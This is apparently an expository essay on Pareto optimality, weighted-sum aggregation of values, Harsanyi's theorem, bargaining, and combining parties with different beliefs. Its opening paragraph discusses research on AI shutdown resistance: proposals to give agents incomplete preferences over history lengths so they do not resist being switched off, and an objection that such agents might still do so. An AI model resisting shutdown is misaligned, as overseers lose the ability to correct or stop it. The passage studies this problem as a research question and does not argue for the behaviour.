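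Wentworth and Lorell took up the question because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. If a system is indifferent between an early and a late shutdown, any small improvement in the late outcome gives it a reason to resist. If it has a preferential gap instead, it also prefers neither outcome, but a small improvement need not change that. Thornley proposes that a system have preferences only between histories of the same length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards such preferences in gridworlds, simple simulated environments in which an agent collects coins and can press buttons that delay shutdown. The reward favours agents that vary the length of their histories, and a fully neutral agent makes every possible length equally likely. Wentworth and Lorell's objection remains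 relevant because behaviour is what matters for shutdown, and an agent safe from money pumps might still adopt a policy that trades gains at one length against losses at another.

### When every possible value can gain

The strict test is much easier to pass if a change brings something useful under every possible value function, and resources are the obvious candidate. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) argues that AI could expand resources so much that people with opposed interests would all be much better off.

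Suppose two parties each hold half of one unit of resources. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with 0.15, down from 0.5. If the total instead grows a thousandfold and is split the same way, the party with the smaller share has 100, which is 200 times what it had. The second change is a gain even for that party under any value function on which more resources are better, so we don't need to know which of those functions is right.

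Drexler also argues that huge growth weakens the motive to grab. For illustration he measures utility by the logarithm of resources. With logarithms to base 10, a tenfold increase counts as +1, and the changes from today are:

| | With 10% of the total | With 50% | With 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total grows by 50% | −0.52 | +0.18 | +0.43 |
| Total grows a thousandfold | +2.30 | +3.00 | +3.26 |

Taking 90% instead of half more than doubles a party's gain after 50% growth, but increases it by less than a tenth after thousandfold growth. Suppose a failed attempt to take 90% leaves the party with what it has today. After 50% growth, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of failing is below 59%. After thousandfold growth, an 8% chance of failure is enough to deter the party. Conflict could also leave the party with less than it has today, which would strengthen the argument.

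The parties must see the whole expansion as one decision, as Drexler notes in a later article also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Thousandfold growth is roughly seventeen successive increases of 50%, and if the parties fight over each increase separately, they face the incentives in the first row every time. Drexler also acknowledges that people may care about their relative position or power over others, and that his argument works only if wealthy parties don't threaten the security of poorer ones. For someone who values only her share of the total, going from 50% to 10% is a loss however large the total becomes.

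Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives more reasons to doubt that growth will satisfy every value. People with very different outlooks now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, partly because these help with almost any goal. That agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might then want to turn lives into undifferentiated bliss, while someone who cares about satisfying preferences might see little value in the result. Some desires also don't fade as people get richer. A person might value having twice as many galaxies twice as much, or want more monuments than a rival has.

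Some of these conflicts leave room for agreement. Forethought calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, a society could be both very blissful and very wise. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than different ones. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because they want the same things for incompatible purposes.

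Growth can make an outcome worse according to value functions that count what others do with their resources. Suppose one party values its own resources, but counts each unit the other party spends on cruelty as m times as bad as a unit of its own is good. The other party always spends 1% of its resources on cruelty. Today each party has 0.5 units, so the outcome's value to the first party is 0.5 − 0.005m. If total resources grow a thousandfold and the first party gets 10% of them, the value becomes 100 − 9m. If m is 10, the value rises from 0.45 to 10. If m is 20, it falls from 0.4 to −80, so the change fails the strict test even though the first party is 200 times richer. With a 10% share, growth is an improvement for the first party only if m is below about 11. An equal division would raise that limit to 100, but would not remove it.

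The parties could try to agree on limits to such uses, perhaps in return for a larger share. But Forethought warns that a majority could also ban something it doesn't much value but a minority values highly. Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. In one of Forethought's examples, Alice does not care about animals and threatens to mistreat them unless Bob, who does care, hands over resources. Handing them over is better for both of them than having the threat carried out, so it passes the strict test against that alternative, even though Bob would have been better off if Alice had never been there.

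## Why Pareto-optimal policies look like weighted sums

The agent that accepted whichever trade came up gained 1 by each of its value functions, so it could tell that accepting was better than refusing without putting the two functions on a common scale. But it would have chosen the same policy by maximising their sum. More generally, if an agent can mix its policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of its value functions, with no negative weights.

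Stuart Armstrong stated this theorem in an online post, *If you don't know the name of the game*. Nisan (2013), in *A fungibility theorem*, restated it as a reason to maximise expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to people who already satisfy its axioms. Someone who is torn between several values and violates the axioms may wonder why she should change, since any single utility function will sometimes recommend an option she doesn't want. Nisan answers that if her current policy isn't Pareto-optimal, maximising the right weighted sum would serve at least one of her values better and none worse.

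### The theorem and its proof

A policy fixes what to do after each possible observation. Let vᵢ(p) be the expected value of policy p by value function i. The theorem needs a mixing condition: for any policies p and q and any probability t, there is a policy r such that, for every i,

vᵢ(r) = t × vᵢ(p) + (1 − t) × vᵢ(q).

An agent can usually get r by spinning a wheel today and then following p or q. If p is Pareto-optimal, there are weights c₁, …, cₙ, none negative and at least one positive, such that no policy has a higher value than p of

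c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ.

(If all the weights could be zero, every policy would maximise the sum and the theorem would be empty.)

The mixing condition excludes some value functions, such as the risk-averse one in the lottery example, which rates an even chance of 0 or 100 at 25 instead of 50. It also fails for someone who has one sweet for two children and thinks tossing a coin is fairer than picking a child. Nisan therefore assumes that the agent has a coin whose use makes no difference under any of the agent's value functions.

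The two trades show how the proof works. These are the expected values of the four basic policies:

| | First value function | Second value function |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the first trade | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the second trade | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Accept both | +1 | +1 |

We can plot each policy on a graph, with its value by the first function on the horizontal axis and by the second on the vertical axis. Mixing two policies gives every point on the straight line between them, so the attainable points fill a rhombus with these four policies at its corners. The points at least as good as (1, 1) by both functions form the region above and to the right of it. Because accepting both trades is Pareto-optimal, this region touches the rhombus only at (1, 1).

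Neither the rhombus nor the shaded region has any dents, so some straight line through (1, 1) separates them. The line can't slope upwards, or it would cut through the shaded region. It must therefore slope downwards or be level or vertical, which means that all its points have the same value of c₁x + c₂y for some non-negative weights c₁ and c₂. No attainable point lies beyond the line, so accepting both trades has the highest weighted sum. One such line is x + y = 2.

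With two value functions, we can show in four steps that there is always such a line:

1. Measure x and y from the Pareto-optimal policy p, so that p is at (0, 0). Any policy that gains by one function must then lose by the other.
2. Suppose one policy raises y by g and lowers x by h, and another raises x by G and lowers y by H. If g/h were greater than H/G, some mix of the two would be better than p by both functions, which is impossible.
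3. So there is a number k that is at least as large as every g/h and no larger than any H/G. (If no policy raises x, we can instead put all the weight on x.)
4. Give x a weight of k and y a weight of 1. The policy that raises y changes the sum by g − kh, and the one that raises x changes it by kG − H. Neither change is positive. A policy that gains by neither function can't raise the sum either.

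Accepting both trades maximises the weighted sum for any k from 1/3 to 3. Always accepting the first trade and accepting the second trade half the time is also Pareto-optimal, but this policy lies on an edge of the rhombus, so it maximises the sum only when k = 3. Refusing both trades does not maximise any weighted sum.

With more than two values, a flat surface called a hyperplane replaces the line. *Proof of fungibility theorem* shrinks the two shapes so that they no longer touch, separates them with a hyperplane, and then returns them to their original size. The argument assumes a finite list of values and doesn't guarantee that a Pareto-optimal policy exists, although one does if the set of attainable points is closed and bounded.

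Some weights would not be an improvement for an agent that refuses both trades. With weights of 5 and 1, it would accept only the first trade and lose 0.5 by the second function. The weights also don't have to be credences. The same weights can come from different combinations of credences and scales, so the theorem gives no special support to weighting values by how likely they are.

If some weights are zero, a policy can maximise the weighted sum without being Pareto-optimal. Suppose Ann could sell the field in two ways, both worth +10 by her income function, but one worth −6 and the other −8 by her land function. If the land function has zero weight, both ways maximise the sum, though only the first can be Pareto-optimal. Requiring every weight to be positive avoids this problem but may exclude some Pareto-optimal policies. For example, if the attainable points fill a circle, the top of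 the circle is Pareto-optimal, but any positive weight on x moves the maximum to the right.

*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that a point is Pareto-optimal if and only if it is among the maximisers at every step of some series of weighted-sum maximisations. Each step after the first considers only the points that tied for best in the previous step. The weights can differ between steps but are never negative, and in the last step they are all positive. If an agent has only finitely many basic policies and their mixtures, as with the two trades, one step with positive weights is enough.

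### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

John Harsanyi had arrived at a weighted sum in 1955 from stronger premises. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state them as follows:

- Each person's evaluation of risky prospects satisfies the expected-utility axioms.
- The overall, moral evaluation of prospects satisfies them too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the Ex-Ante Pareto principle.)

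It follows that the overall evaluation ranks prospects by a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this with fruit, and their proof works just as well for Ann and Ben:

1. Suppose both like bananas best and coconuts least. For each of them, a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Overall utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts.
2. Let a be Ann's utility for an apple, so that an apple is as good for her as a chance a of a banana and otherwise a coconut. If Ben gets a coconut regardless, the overall evaluation must agree with Ann's. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Ben therefore has overall utility a × w, where w is the overall utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Ben.
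3. In the same way, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Ben has overall utility s × v, where s is Ben's utility for a strawberry and v is the overall utility of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Ben.
4. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry, and tails gives both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Ben a strawberry. Each person faces the same chances either way, so by Ex-Ante Pareto the tosses are equally good overall.
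5. The first toss has half the overall utility of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Ben. The second has ½(aw + sv). So giving Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry has overall utility aw + sv.

Someone who cares about equality may object to step 4, because the first toss treats Ann and Ben alike however the coin lands, while the second always leaves only one of them with a coconut. She then has to give up one of the premises. Some critics reject Ex-Ante Pareto for risky prospects but keep it for certain outcomes, and others reject the Independence axiom for the overall evaluation.

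Overall utility stays close to a weighted sum even if the Pareto principle holds only approximately. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, allows the overall evaluation to rank an option below another that is no better for anyone, but by at most some amount ε. Overall utility then differs from some weighted sum by at most ε/2. For example, if overall utility runs from 0 to 100 and the largest such gap is 4, some weighted sum is within 2 points of it everywhere.

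Harsanyi assumes an overall utility function and shows what form it must have. Armstrong's theorem assumes only that the separate values have expected utilities and that the chosen policy is Pareto-optimal, so it can apply to someone who doesn't yet have an overall utility function. Harsanyi's conclusion is stronger, though, because one evaluation covers all prospects and his weights are therefore the same for every comparison, while Armstrong's theorem gives weights for one policy in one set of policies. Both theorems rely on shared probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) stress that Harsanyi's results do not extend well to Savage's framework, where parties can have different priors.

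### Different choices, different weights

In the discussion of *A fungibility theorem*, Wei Dai objected that a rule can always choose a Pareto-optimal option without maximising any fixed weighted sum. The weights may have to change with the options.

The Nash bargaining solution is such a rule. Suppose Ann gains x and Ben gains y, neither gains anything without agreement, and the best available agreements satisfy x + y = 1. The Nash solution maximizes the product xy, so each gains 0.5, and the weights that fit this choice are 1:1. If the best agreements instead satisfy x/2 + y = 1, Ann gains 1 and Ben gains 0.5, and the weights that fit are 1:2. With weights of 1:1, the sum would be largest when Ann gets everything, at 2 instead of 1.5. So no single pair of weights fits both choices.

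Nisan replied that someone with a prior over the situations she may face, and the ability to commit herself, really faces only one choice, namely which policy to adopt. Suppose each set of agreements has a probability of 1/2:

| | If x + y = 1 | If x/2 + y = 1 | Expected gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution in each situation | Ann 0.5, Ben 0.5 | Ann 1, Ben 0.5 | Ann 0.75, Ben 0.5 |
| A policy with weights 1:2 | Ann 0, Ben 1 | Ann 1.6, Ben 0.2 | Ann 0.8, Ben 0.6 |
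| Nash solution for the whole policy | Ann 0, Ben 1 | Ann 2, Ben 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0.5 |

Bargaining separately in each situation isn't Pareto-optimal in advance, because the policy in the second row gives both Ann and Ben a higher expected gain. Ben gives up less for each unit Ann gains in the second situation, so it is better for her to take her share there and for him to take his in the first. They have to commit to this policy, because if the first situation (x + y = 1) arises, Ann gets nothing and would rather renegotiate.

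The last row also depends on the prior. The Nash solution for the whole policy fits only weights of 1:2 if the second situation has a probability of 3/4, and only 1:1 if that probability is 1/4. This supports Wei Dai's rejoinder that different priors still lead to different weights, so no single weighted sum can replace the rule. Nisan accepted a related point in an addendum. The weighted sums that improve on a person's current policy depend on her beliefs, and it isn't clear whether she should use her current beliefs or her earlier ones.

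If the parties also want the timing of the decision not to matter, the weights can no longer change with the options. Call a rule linear if applying it to the whole policy in advance gives the same expected gains as applying it in each situation. The Nash solution isn't linear, since the table shows that it gives (1, 0.5) when applied in advance and (0.75, 0.5) when applied in each situation. Myerson (1981) proved in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* that a linear rule which always gives Pareto-optimal results must maximise a weighted sum. According to Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022), in *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions*, the theorem needs only a weaker Pareto condition, which excludes an option only when another is better for everyone.

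Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, likewise finds that the Nash solution can't be the choice of someone who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Peitler adds conditions which imply that randomising makes nobody strictly better or worse off, and derives the relative utilitarian solution. This maximises the sum of the parties' gains after dividing each by the largest gain that party could get. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution* derives the same solution from Nash's axioms, replacing the axiom about removing options with a weak form of linearity. But the solution's weights also vary with the available options. They are 1:1 when x + y = 1 and 1:2 when x/2 + y = 1, since Ann could then gain up to 2.

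Parties who expect to deal with each other repeatedly could fix the weights at the start. *Gains from trade*, another online essay, recommends this to agents who don't know how often they will meet or in what circumstances. It says they should agree on a common scale, add their utility functions and both maximise the sum from then on. I think this is good advice if both trust the commitment. But each party's expected gain depends on the scale, so they still have to bargain over it.

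### Working out the weights

Wei Dai also questioned whether the weights are useful. Suppose two people want an AI to make a joint choice for them. They could find the Pareto-optimal policies, apply the Nash solution, read the weights off the slope of the frontier at that point, and give the AI the weighted sum to maximise. The AI would then find the policy they had already chosen, so Dai asked why they wouldn't just tell it to apply the Nash solution.

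One reply to the claim that there is no good reason to take the longer route was that the theorem only shows that suitable weights exist, and doesn't require anyone to look for them. Nisan and Wei Dai traced part of their disagreement to this point, since a policy can maximise a weighted sum even if the agent never calculates one. The committee that signs a contract to accept both trades behaves as if it used equal weights, although its members only agreed to give up some vetoes.

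The parties may also have some other basis for the weights. In one commenter's example, two people pool their money for a lottery ticket that may win them a koala, a lemur or a macaw. They could base the weights on how much each has paid, or on whose taste in animals they trust more. Rough weights may be enough. The three tickets have these expected utilities:

| | Ticket A | Ticket B | Ticket C |
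|---|---|---|---|
| First buyer | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Second buyer | 1.30 | 1.24 | 1.86 |

Ticket C is better than A for both buyers. It is also better than B unless the first buyer's utility has more than 31 times the weight of the second's. The buyers can therefore choose C without settling the weights more precisely than that.

Another commenter doubted that Pareto optimality matters much in practice. Suppose there are ten values. Option A scores 100 on the first and 0 on the rest, B scores 99.99 on the first and 50 on the rest, and C scores 99.98 on the first and 45 on the rest. A and B are Pareto-optimal and C is not, but most people would rather have C than A. A procedure that always finds a Pareto-optimal option might choose A, while a less rigorous one might choose C.

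The example shows that a Pareto-optimal choice isn't always sensible, but weights can help identify the ones that aren't. If the other nine values count equally, A maximises a weighted sum only if the first value has at least 45,000 times the weight of each of them. Someone who finds that ratio absurd can rule out A without knowing the right ratio. She can also check whether her own decisions imply inconsistent ratios, which doesn't require knowing the right one either. In the example with two sets of agreements, Ann and Ben could both gain because the Nash solution traded her gains for his at different rates in the two situations.

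### Food and water

A more serious objection is that raising the expectation of every value can make things worse. In an example from the same discussion, someone with f units of food and w units of water survives for

0.001f + 0.001w + min(f, w)

days, where neither f nor w can exceed 1,000. With 100 of each, she lives for about 100 days. With 1,000 of one and none of the other, she lives for one day. But if she tosses a coin to decide which of the two to take 1,000 of, she expects 500 units of food and 500 of water, five times what the balanced option provides. By the values "food" and "water", the coin toss is a Pareto improvement in expectation, and it kills her within a day.

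Maximizing a weighted sum leads to the same bad choice. Whatever the weights, one of the two resources has at least half the total weight, so 1,000 units of it count for at least five times as much as 100 units of each.

One reply is that the list of values should contain days of survival instead of food and water, since she wants food and water in order to survive. By that value, the balanced option is clearly best. Changing the list can also help when there really are two values. Suppose a person thinks that her own happiness x is worth little if others are unhappy, and that their happiness y is worth little if she is unhappy. One commenter proposed the values min(x, 10y) and min(y, 10x). A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives x and y an expectation of 5 each, so by the original values it is better than a certain (2, 2). By the new values, the coin toss is worth 0 and 0, while (2,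 2) is worth 2 and 2.

Nisan replied that the argument for weighted sums assumes that a person wants to maximise the expectation of each value whenever the expectations of the others stay the same. Food doesn't meet this assumption, because someone with 3 units of water and no food would rather have 3 units of food for certain than a 50% chance of 7, even though the gamble has a higher expectation of food.

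The critic then changed the example so that she survives for f × w days. With 3 units of water, she should now prefer the gamble, because it gives her an expected 10.5 days instead of 9. But the assumption still fails. Suppose one option gives her 3 units of each for certain, and another gives her an even chance of 6 units of food and no water, or 6 units of water and no food. Both give the same expected food and water, but she lives for 9 days with the first and 0 days with the second. The theorem is a guide only if it doesn't matter whether high amounts of one value come together with high amounts of another.

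The critic agreed, and asked whether what people usually call their values meets this condition. Many of these values probably don't. A person who values total happiness and average happiness may want a reasonable amount of both, and would therefore reject some gambles that raise the expectation of each. The egalitarian who objects to step 4 of Harsanyi's proof likewise cares whether Ann and Ben do well in the same outcomes.

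The condition is easier to defend for Ann's two possible value functions, since each rates the whole outcome and she will come to hold only one of them. Suppose one deal is worth +3 by both functions, and another depends on a coin toss. Heads is worth +6 by the income function and 0 by the land function, and tails is the reverse. If the coin has no connection with her later values, she expects 3 from either deal, whichever function she comes to hold. But if she already cared about both income and land, and had little use for either without the other, she would be in the same position as the person with the food and the water.

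## When the parties hold different beliefs

Two people can both expect to gain from a change simply because they disagree about the facts. In an example from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a robot divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0.

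The robot could split the cake. Or it could give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, in which case each of them expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

Based on their own beliefs, both expect more from the bet than the 20 they would get from a split, so the bet is a Pareto improvement in expectation. But one of them will get nothing, whatever colour the cake turns out to be.

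The bet appeals to them only because they disagree so strongly. If each assigned probability p to their own colour, they would prefer the bet only if 30p > 20, or p > 2/3.

### Why the weights have to move

Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximises r times Alice's utility plus 1 − r times Bob's, for some fixed r. The cake's colour affects neither utility. If r is below 1/3, the robot gives everything to Bob. If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, it splits the cake, and if r is above 2/3, it gives everything to Alice.

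When r is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, so the robot could choose between them based on the cake's colour. With r = 2/3, for example, it could give Alice all of a red cake and half of a green one. Alice would then expect 29, but Bob would expect 18. Critch and Russell prove that every policy of this kind is worse than the bet for at least one of Alice and Bob.

Their main theorem describes what the robot must do instead. It starts with a weight for each party, w₁ and w₂. After each observation it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot observed, and then maximises

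w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁ + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂.

Here E₁ is Alice's expected utility by her own updated beliefs, and E₂ is Bob's by his. (The probabilities take the robot's past actions as given, so nobody gains weight by predicting what the robot itself will do.)

With equal starting weights, a red cake changes the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's from 1:1 to 9:1. If we leave out the common factor of ½, giving the whole cake to Alice scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. A green cake changes the ratio to 1:9, so Bob gets the whole cake. Any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same bet.

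The weights also carry over to later decisions. Suppose a second cake arrives tomorrow, Alice and Bob hold the same 90% beliefs about it whatever colour today's cake is, and their utilities from the two cakes add up. After two red cakes, the ratio is 81:1. After one red and one green cake, it is back to 1:1, because both gave that sequence the same probability, and the robot splits the second cake. Alice therefore expects

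0.81 × 30 + 0.18 × 20 = 27.9

from the second cake, and so does Bob. A separate bet on the second cake would give them only 27 each.

If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the robot would always multiply both weights by the same number. Their ratio would never change, so the robot could maximise a fixed weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

### One agent with two possible outlooks

The proof that Pareto-optimal policies maximise a weighted sum still works here. It needs only a number for how good each policy is for each party, and Alice's number can come from her probabilities and Bob's from his. Fixed weights therefore select the bet if the robot applies them to what Alice and Bob expect before the cake arrives, since 27 + 27 is more than 20 + 20. The weights have to change only if the robot updates those expectations on the colour.

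Critch and Russell also show, in their mixture lemma, that we can read the weights as probabilities. A single agent could believe that the toss of a biased coin, which it never sees, has decided whose beliefs are true and whose utility function is the right one to maximise. The coin picks Alice with probability w₁ and Bob with probability w₂. This agent's expected utility from a policy is w₁E₁ + w₂E₂, so every Pareto-optimal policy for Alice and Bob is optimal for some such agent. The converse holds if both weights are positive.

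For this agent, the shift in weights is ordinary updating. If the coin is fair, a red cake raises the probability of Alice's outlook from 0.5 to 0.9, and the agent gives her the cake.

A similar shift seems sensible when someone combines expert opinions. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang 2024) gives an example in which an optimist assigns a 90% chance to no disease outbreak and a 10% chance to a mild one, while a pessimist is certain of a severe outbreak. The experts then learn that there is an outbreak, so the optimist becomes certain that it is mild. Averaging their new opinions gives a mild outbreak a probability of 1/2. But averaging their original opinions and then updating gives it only 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, because the optimist had thought an outbreak so unlikely.

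Yang argues that requiring the two procedures to agree is a mistake, because the optimist should lose credibility. Under that requirement and two unanimity conditions, the decision-maker would always have to adopt the same expert's beliefs. But Yang's experts lose influence only over a forecast, whereas Alice gains cake as well as credibility.

### What the mixture lemma does and doesn't support

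The agent in the lemma handles unknown values in the standard way, by averaging over pairs of facts and value functions. Expected utility can therefore represent any Pareto-optimal compromise between parties who differ in both beliefs and values, provided they can mix policies at random.

However, nobody needs to believe in the coin. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, offers two interpretations of the lemma, one in which the robot settles bets and another in which it learns which values are correct by observing the world. Critch calls the second interpretation a bit unnatural, but suggests that someone who reached such a compromise between several outlooks might feel as if they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

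That feeling would be misleading in the cake example, because the colour is no evidence that Alice's wishes matter more than Bob's. When a recession made both default and income values more likely, Ann had a reason to think that those facts and values went together. With Alice and Bob, the connection exists only because each outlook happens to belong to one person. The weights also do not measure how credible anyone's values are, since they depend partly on the units of each party's utilities.

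The lemma also doesn't determine which Pareto-optimal policy the parties should choose. Giving Alice every cake is Pareto-optimal, but Critch points out that a party with a better option outside the agreement won't sign. Critch and Russell also assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and no longer want to revise their own. If Bob had seen the baker buy green colouring, Alice would want to know that before betting.

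The parties may also lie about their beliefs, a problem Critch leaves for later work. Suppose the robot uses equal starting weights and Alice claims to think red and green equally likely. A red cake changes the ratio to 5:1, so the robot still gives it to her. But a green cake changes it only to 5:9, so the robot splits it. Alice now expects 29 instead of 27 by her real beliefs. Bob expects 18, which is less than he would get if the robot split every cake.

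### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Even if Alice and Bob are honest and keep their agreement, one may doubt that their both wanting the bet makes it a good one. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, raise this doubt with a duel. Two gentlemen can fight or back down. To each of them, winning is worth 1, not fighting 0, and losing, which is fatal, −5. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so each expects

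0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = +0.1

and prefers to fight. The duel is a Pareto improvement in expectation, but the gentlemen can't both be right about their chances. If they shared a belief about who would win, at most one of them would want to fight, because a duel is worthwhile only for someone whose chance of winning is above 5/6.

The economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), he objects that the Pareto principle does not distinguish between people who agree for the same reasons and people who agree for different ones. The gentlemen agree only because their disagreement about which outcome is better cancels out their disagreement about which is likely.

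The disputed fact can also be what somebody will value. Suppose Ben offers to buy Ann's half of the field at a good price, and to let her buy it back later at a much higher one. They agree about everything except what she will come to care about:

| | Ann comes to want income | Ann comes to care about the land |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | +4 | −6 |
| Ben | −2 | +3 |

If Ann wants income, she keeps the money and Ben has overpaid. If she cares about the land, she buys her half back at a loss. Ann is 90% sure she will want income, so she expects to gain 3. Ben is 90% sure she will care about the land, so he expects to gain 2.5. But if they both assigned the same probability q to Ann wanting income, Ann would expect to gain only if q were above 0.6, and Ben only if it were below 0.6.

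Ann may well have better evidence than Ben about her own later tastes, but her forecast need not settle the matter. People can be wrong about their later tastes, and Ben makes his offer because he thinks Ann is wrong about hers.

### Why one shared belief cannot serve everyone

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, showed that Harsanyi's way of combining preferences fails when people have different beliefs. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, states Mongin's result as follows. Suppose each individual maximises expected utility using their own probabilities, and society does the same using its own probabilities and utilities. If society also respects every unanimous preference, its preferences must be identical to those of one individual, unless everyone has the same beliefs or the same utility function.

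We can see why by giving Alice and Bob separate treats:

1. Alice will get a treat if the cake is red. Bob is indifferent to her treats, so unanimity requires society to judge this prospect as Alice does.
2. Alice finds it exactly as good as a lottery ticket with an agreed 90% chance of the same treat. If society gives her utility any weight, its own probability of red must therefore be 0.9.
3. A treat that only Bob cares about shows in the same way that society's probability of red must be 0.1, if it gives Bob's utility any weight.
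4. Society can't have both probabilities, so it has to ignore one of them.

The robot in the cake example seems to do the impossible. It ignores nobody, and no alternative policy is better for both Alice and Bob by their own beliefs. It manages this by judging Alice's treats with her probabilities and Bob's with his. If a and b are Alice's and Bob's utilities, we can describe the robot as thinking that red and green are equally likely and maximising

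0.9a + 0.1b if the cake is red, and 0.1a + 0.9b if it is green.

This is expected utility, but the utility depends on the colour of the cake, although neither owner cares about the colour. The robot's ranking of outcomes reverses between red and green, which violates Savage's State Neutrality just as Ann's reversal between income and land does. Expected utility is therefore enough for a Pareto-optimal compromise between people with different beliefs only if we allow state-dependent utilities. The probability of 1/2 is also arbitrary, since we could use other probabilities and adjust the utilities to match.

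### Restricting the Pareto principle

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give up the requirement that society respect every unanimous preference. They call an option a lottery if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its outcomes. Society must be indifferent between two lotteries if everyone in it is, and they impose no such condition on other options. They prove that this holds if and only if society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions and its beliefs are a weighted average of their beliefs. (Further conditions are needed to rule out negative weights.)

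The cake bet is not a lottery in this sense, so society need not follow Alice's and Bob's agreement to bet. If society weighs their utilities equally, it prefers the split, which produces a total of 40, while the bet produces 30 whatever the colour. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society cannot justify a duel by the fact that both gentlemen want it, though they don't claim that society should forbid duels.

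But people can also agree on a probability for bad reasons. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses a problem that Mongin and Marcus Pivato call complementary ignorance. Suppose a cake will be red if the baker has red colouring and the customer asked for red. Alice has seen the colouring, Bob has overheard the order, and each assigns a probability of 1/2 to the condition they don't know about. They agree that the chance of a red cake is 1/2, although their combined knowledge would make them certain that the cake will be red. If both prefer a sure gain of 1 to a gain of 1.5 that depends on the cake being red, the restricted principle requires society to follow their preference, and each gains 0.5 less than they could have.

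Another approach is to respect unanimity only when everyone ranks the relevant outcomes in the same way. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe a principle of this kind, the common-taste Pareto principle, which Danan and colleagues proposed in 2016. Alice and Bob rank "all to Alice" and "all to Bob" in opposite ways, so this principle does not apply to their bet either.

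Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that can apply even when both beliefs and tastes differ. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it under their own beliefs, and if there is some single belief, which nobody has to hold, under which they would all prefer it. The cake bet fails when compared with a split, because Alice would prefer the bet only if the probability of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3.

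The test does allow people to share risks despite disagreeing. In one of the paper's examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will earn $10 million if it succeeds and lose the $1 million investment if it fails. She won't risk her own money, so Barry puts up the million in return for half the profit. Agnes thinks the company has a 90% chance of success, and Barry thinks 30%. Barry cares only about the expected amount of money, so he would invest at any probability above 1/6. Either person's belief would justify the deal for both.

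A pure bet never passes the test. Suppose everyone starts with a sure amount of money, cares only about their own money and doesn't enjoy risk. A bet only moves money between them, so under any shared belief their expected gains add up to zero. At least one of them therefore expects no gain and has no reason to take the risk.

This proof doesn't cover every wager on Ann's future values, because how much money is worth to her depends on what she comes to care about. Suppose a unit of money is worth 1 to her if she wants income and 0.2 if she cares about the land, while Ben always values it at 1. Ben promises to pay her 10 if she wants income, and she promises to pay him 12 if she cares about the land. If both think each outcome equally likely, Ann expects to gain ½ × 10 − ½ × 2.4 = 3.8 and Ben expects to gain 1. Both can expect to gain under the same beliefs, even though the wager resembles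 the buy-back deal, because it insures Ann by giving her money when she values it more and taking it when she values it less.

The paper also discusses two stricter tests. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong require the shared belief to be a weighted average of beliefs the parties actually hold. Gabrielle Gayer suggested requiring every party to gain by every party's beliefs. To see the difference, suppose Ann thinks there is a 1/2 chance that she will come to want income, but Ben thinks the chance is only 1/4. Ben gains 5 from the original sale either way. Ann expects to gain 2 by her own belief but to lose 2 by Ben's, so the sale fails Gayer's test.

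| | Cake bet | Buy-back deal | Start-up | Sale of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party gains by its own beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreed probabilities only, or common tastes only | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| No-betting test | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Every party gains by every party's beliefs | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |

We can check the second condition of the no-betting test without knowing what anyone believes. This is an advantage, but it also makes the test lenient. The sale would still pass if all the evidence supported Ben's forecast, because Ann's mistaken forecast would justify it for both of them.

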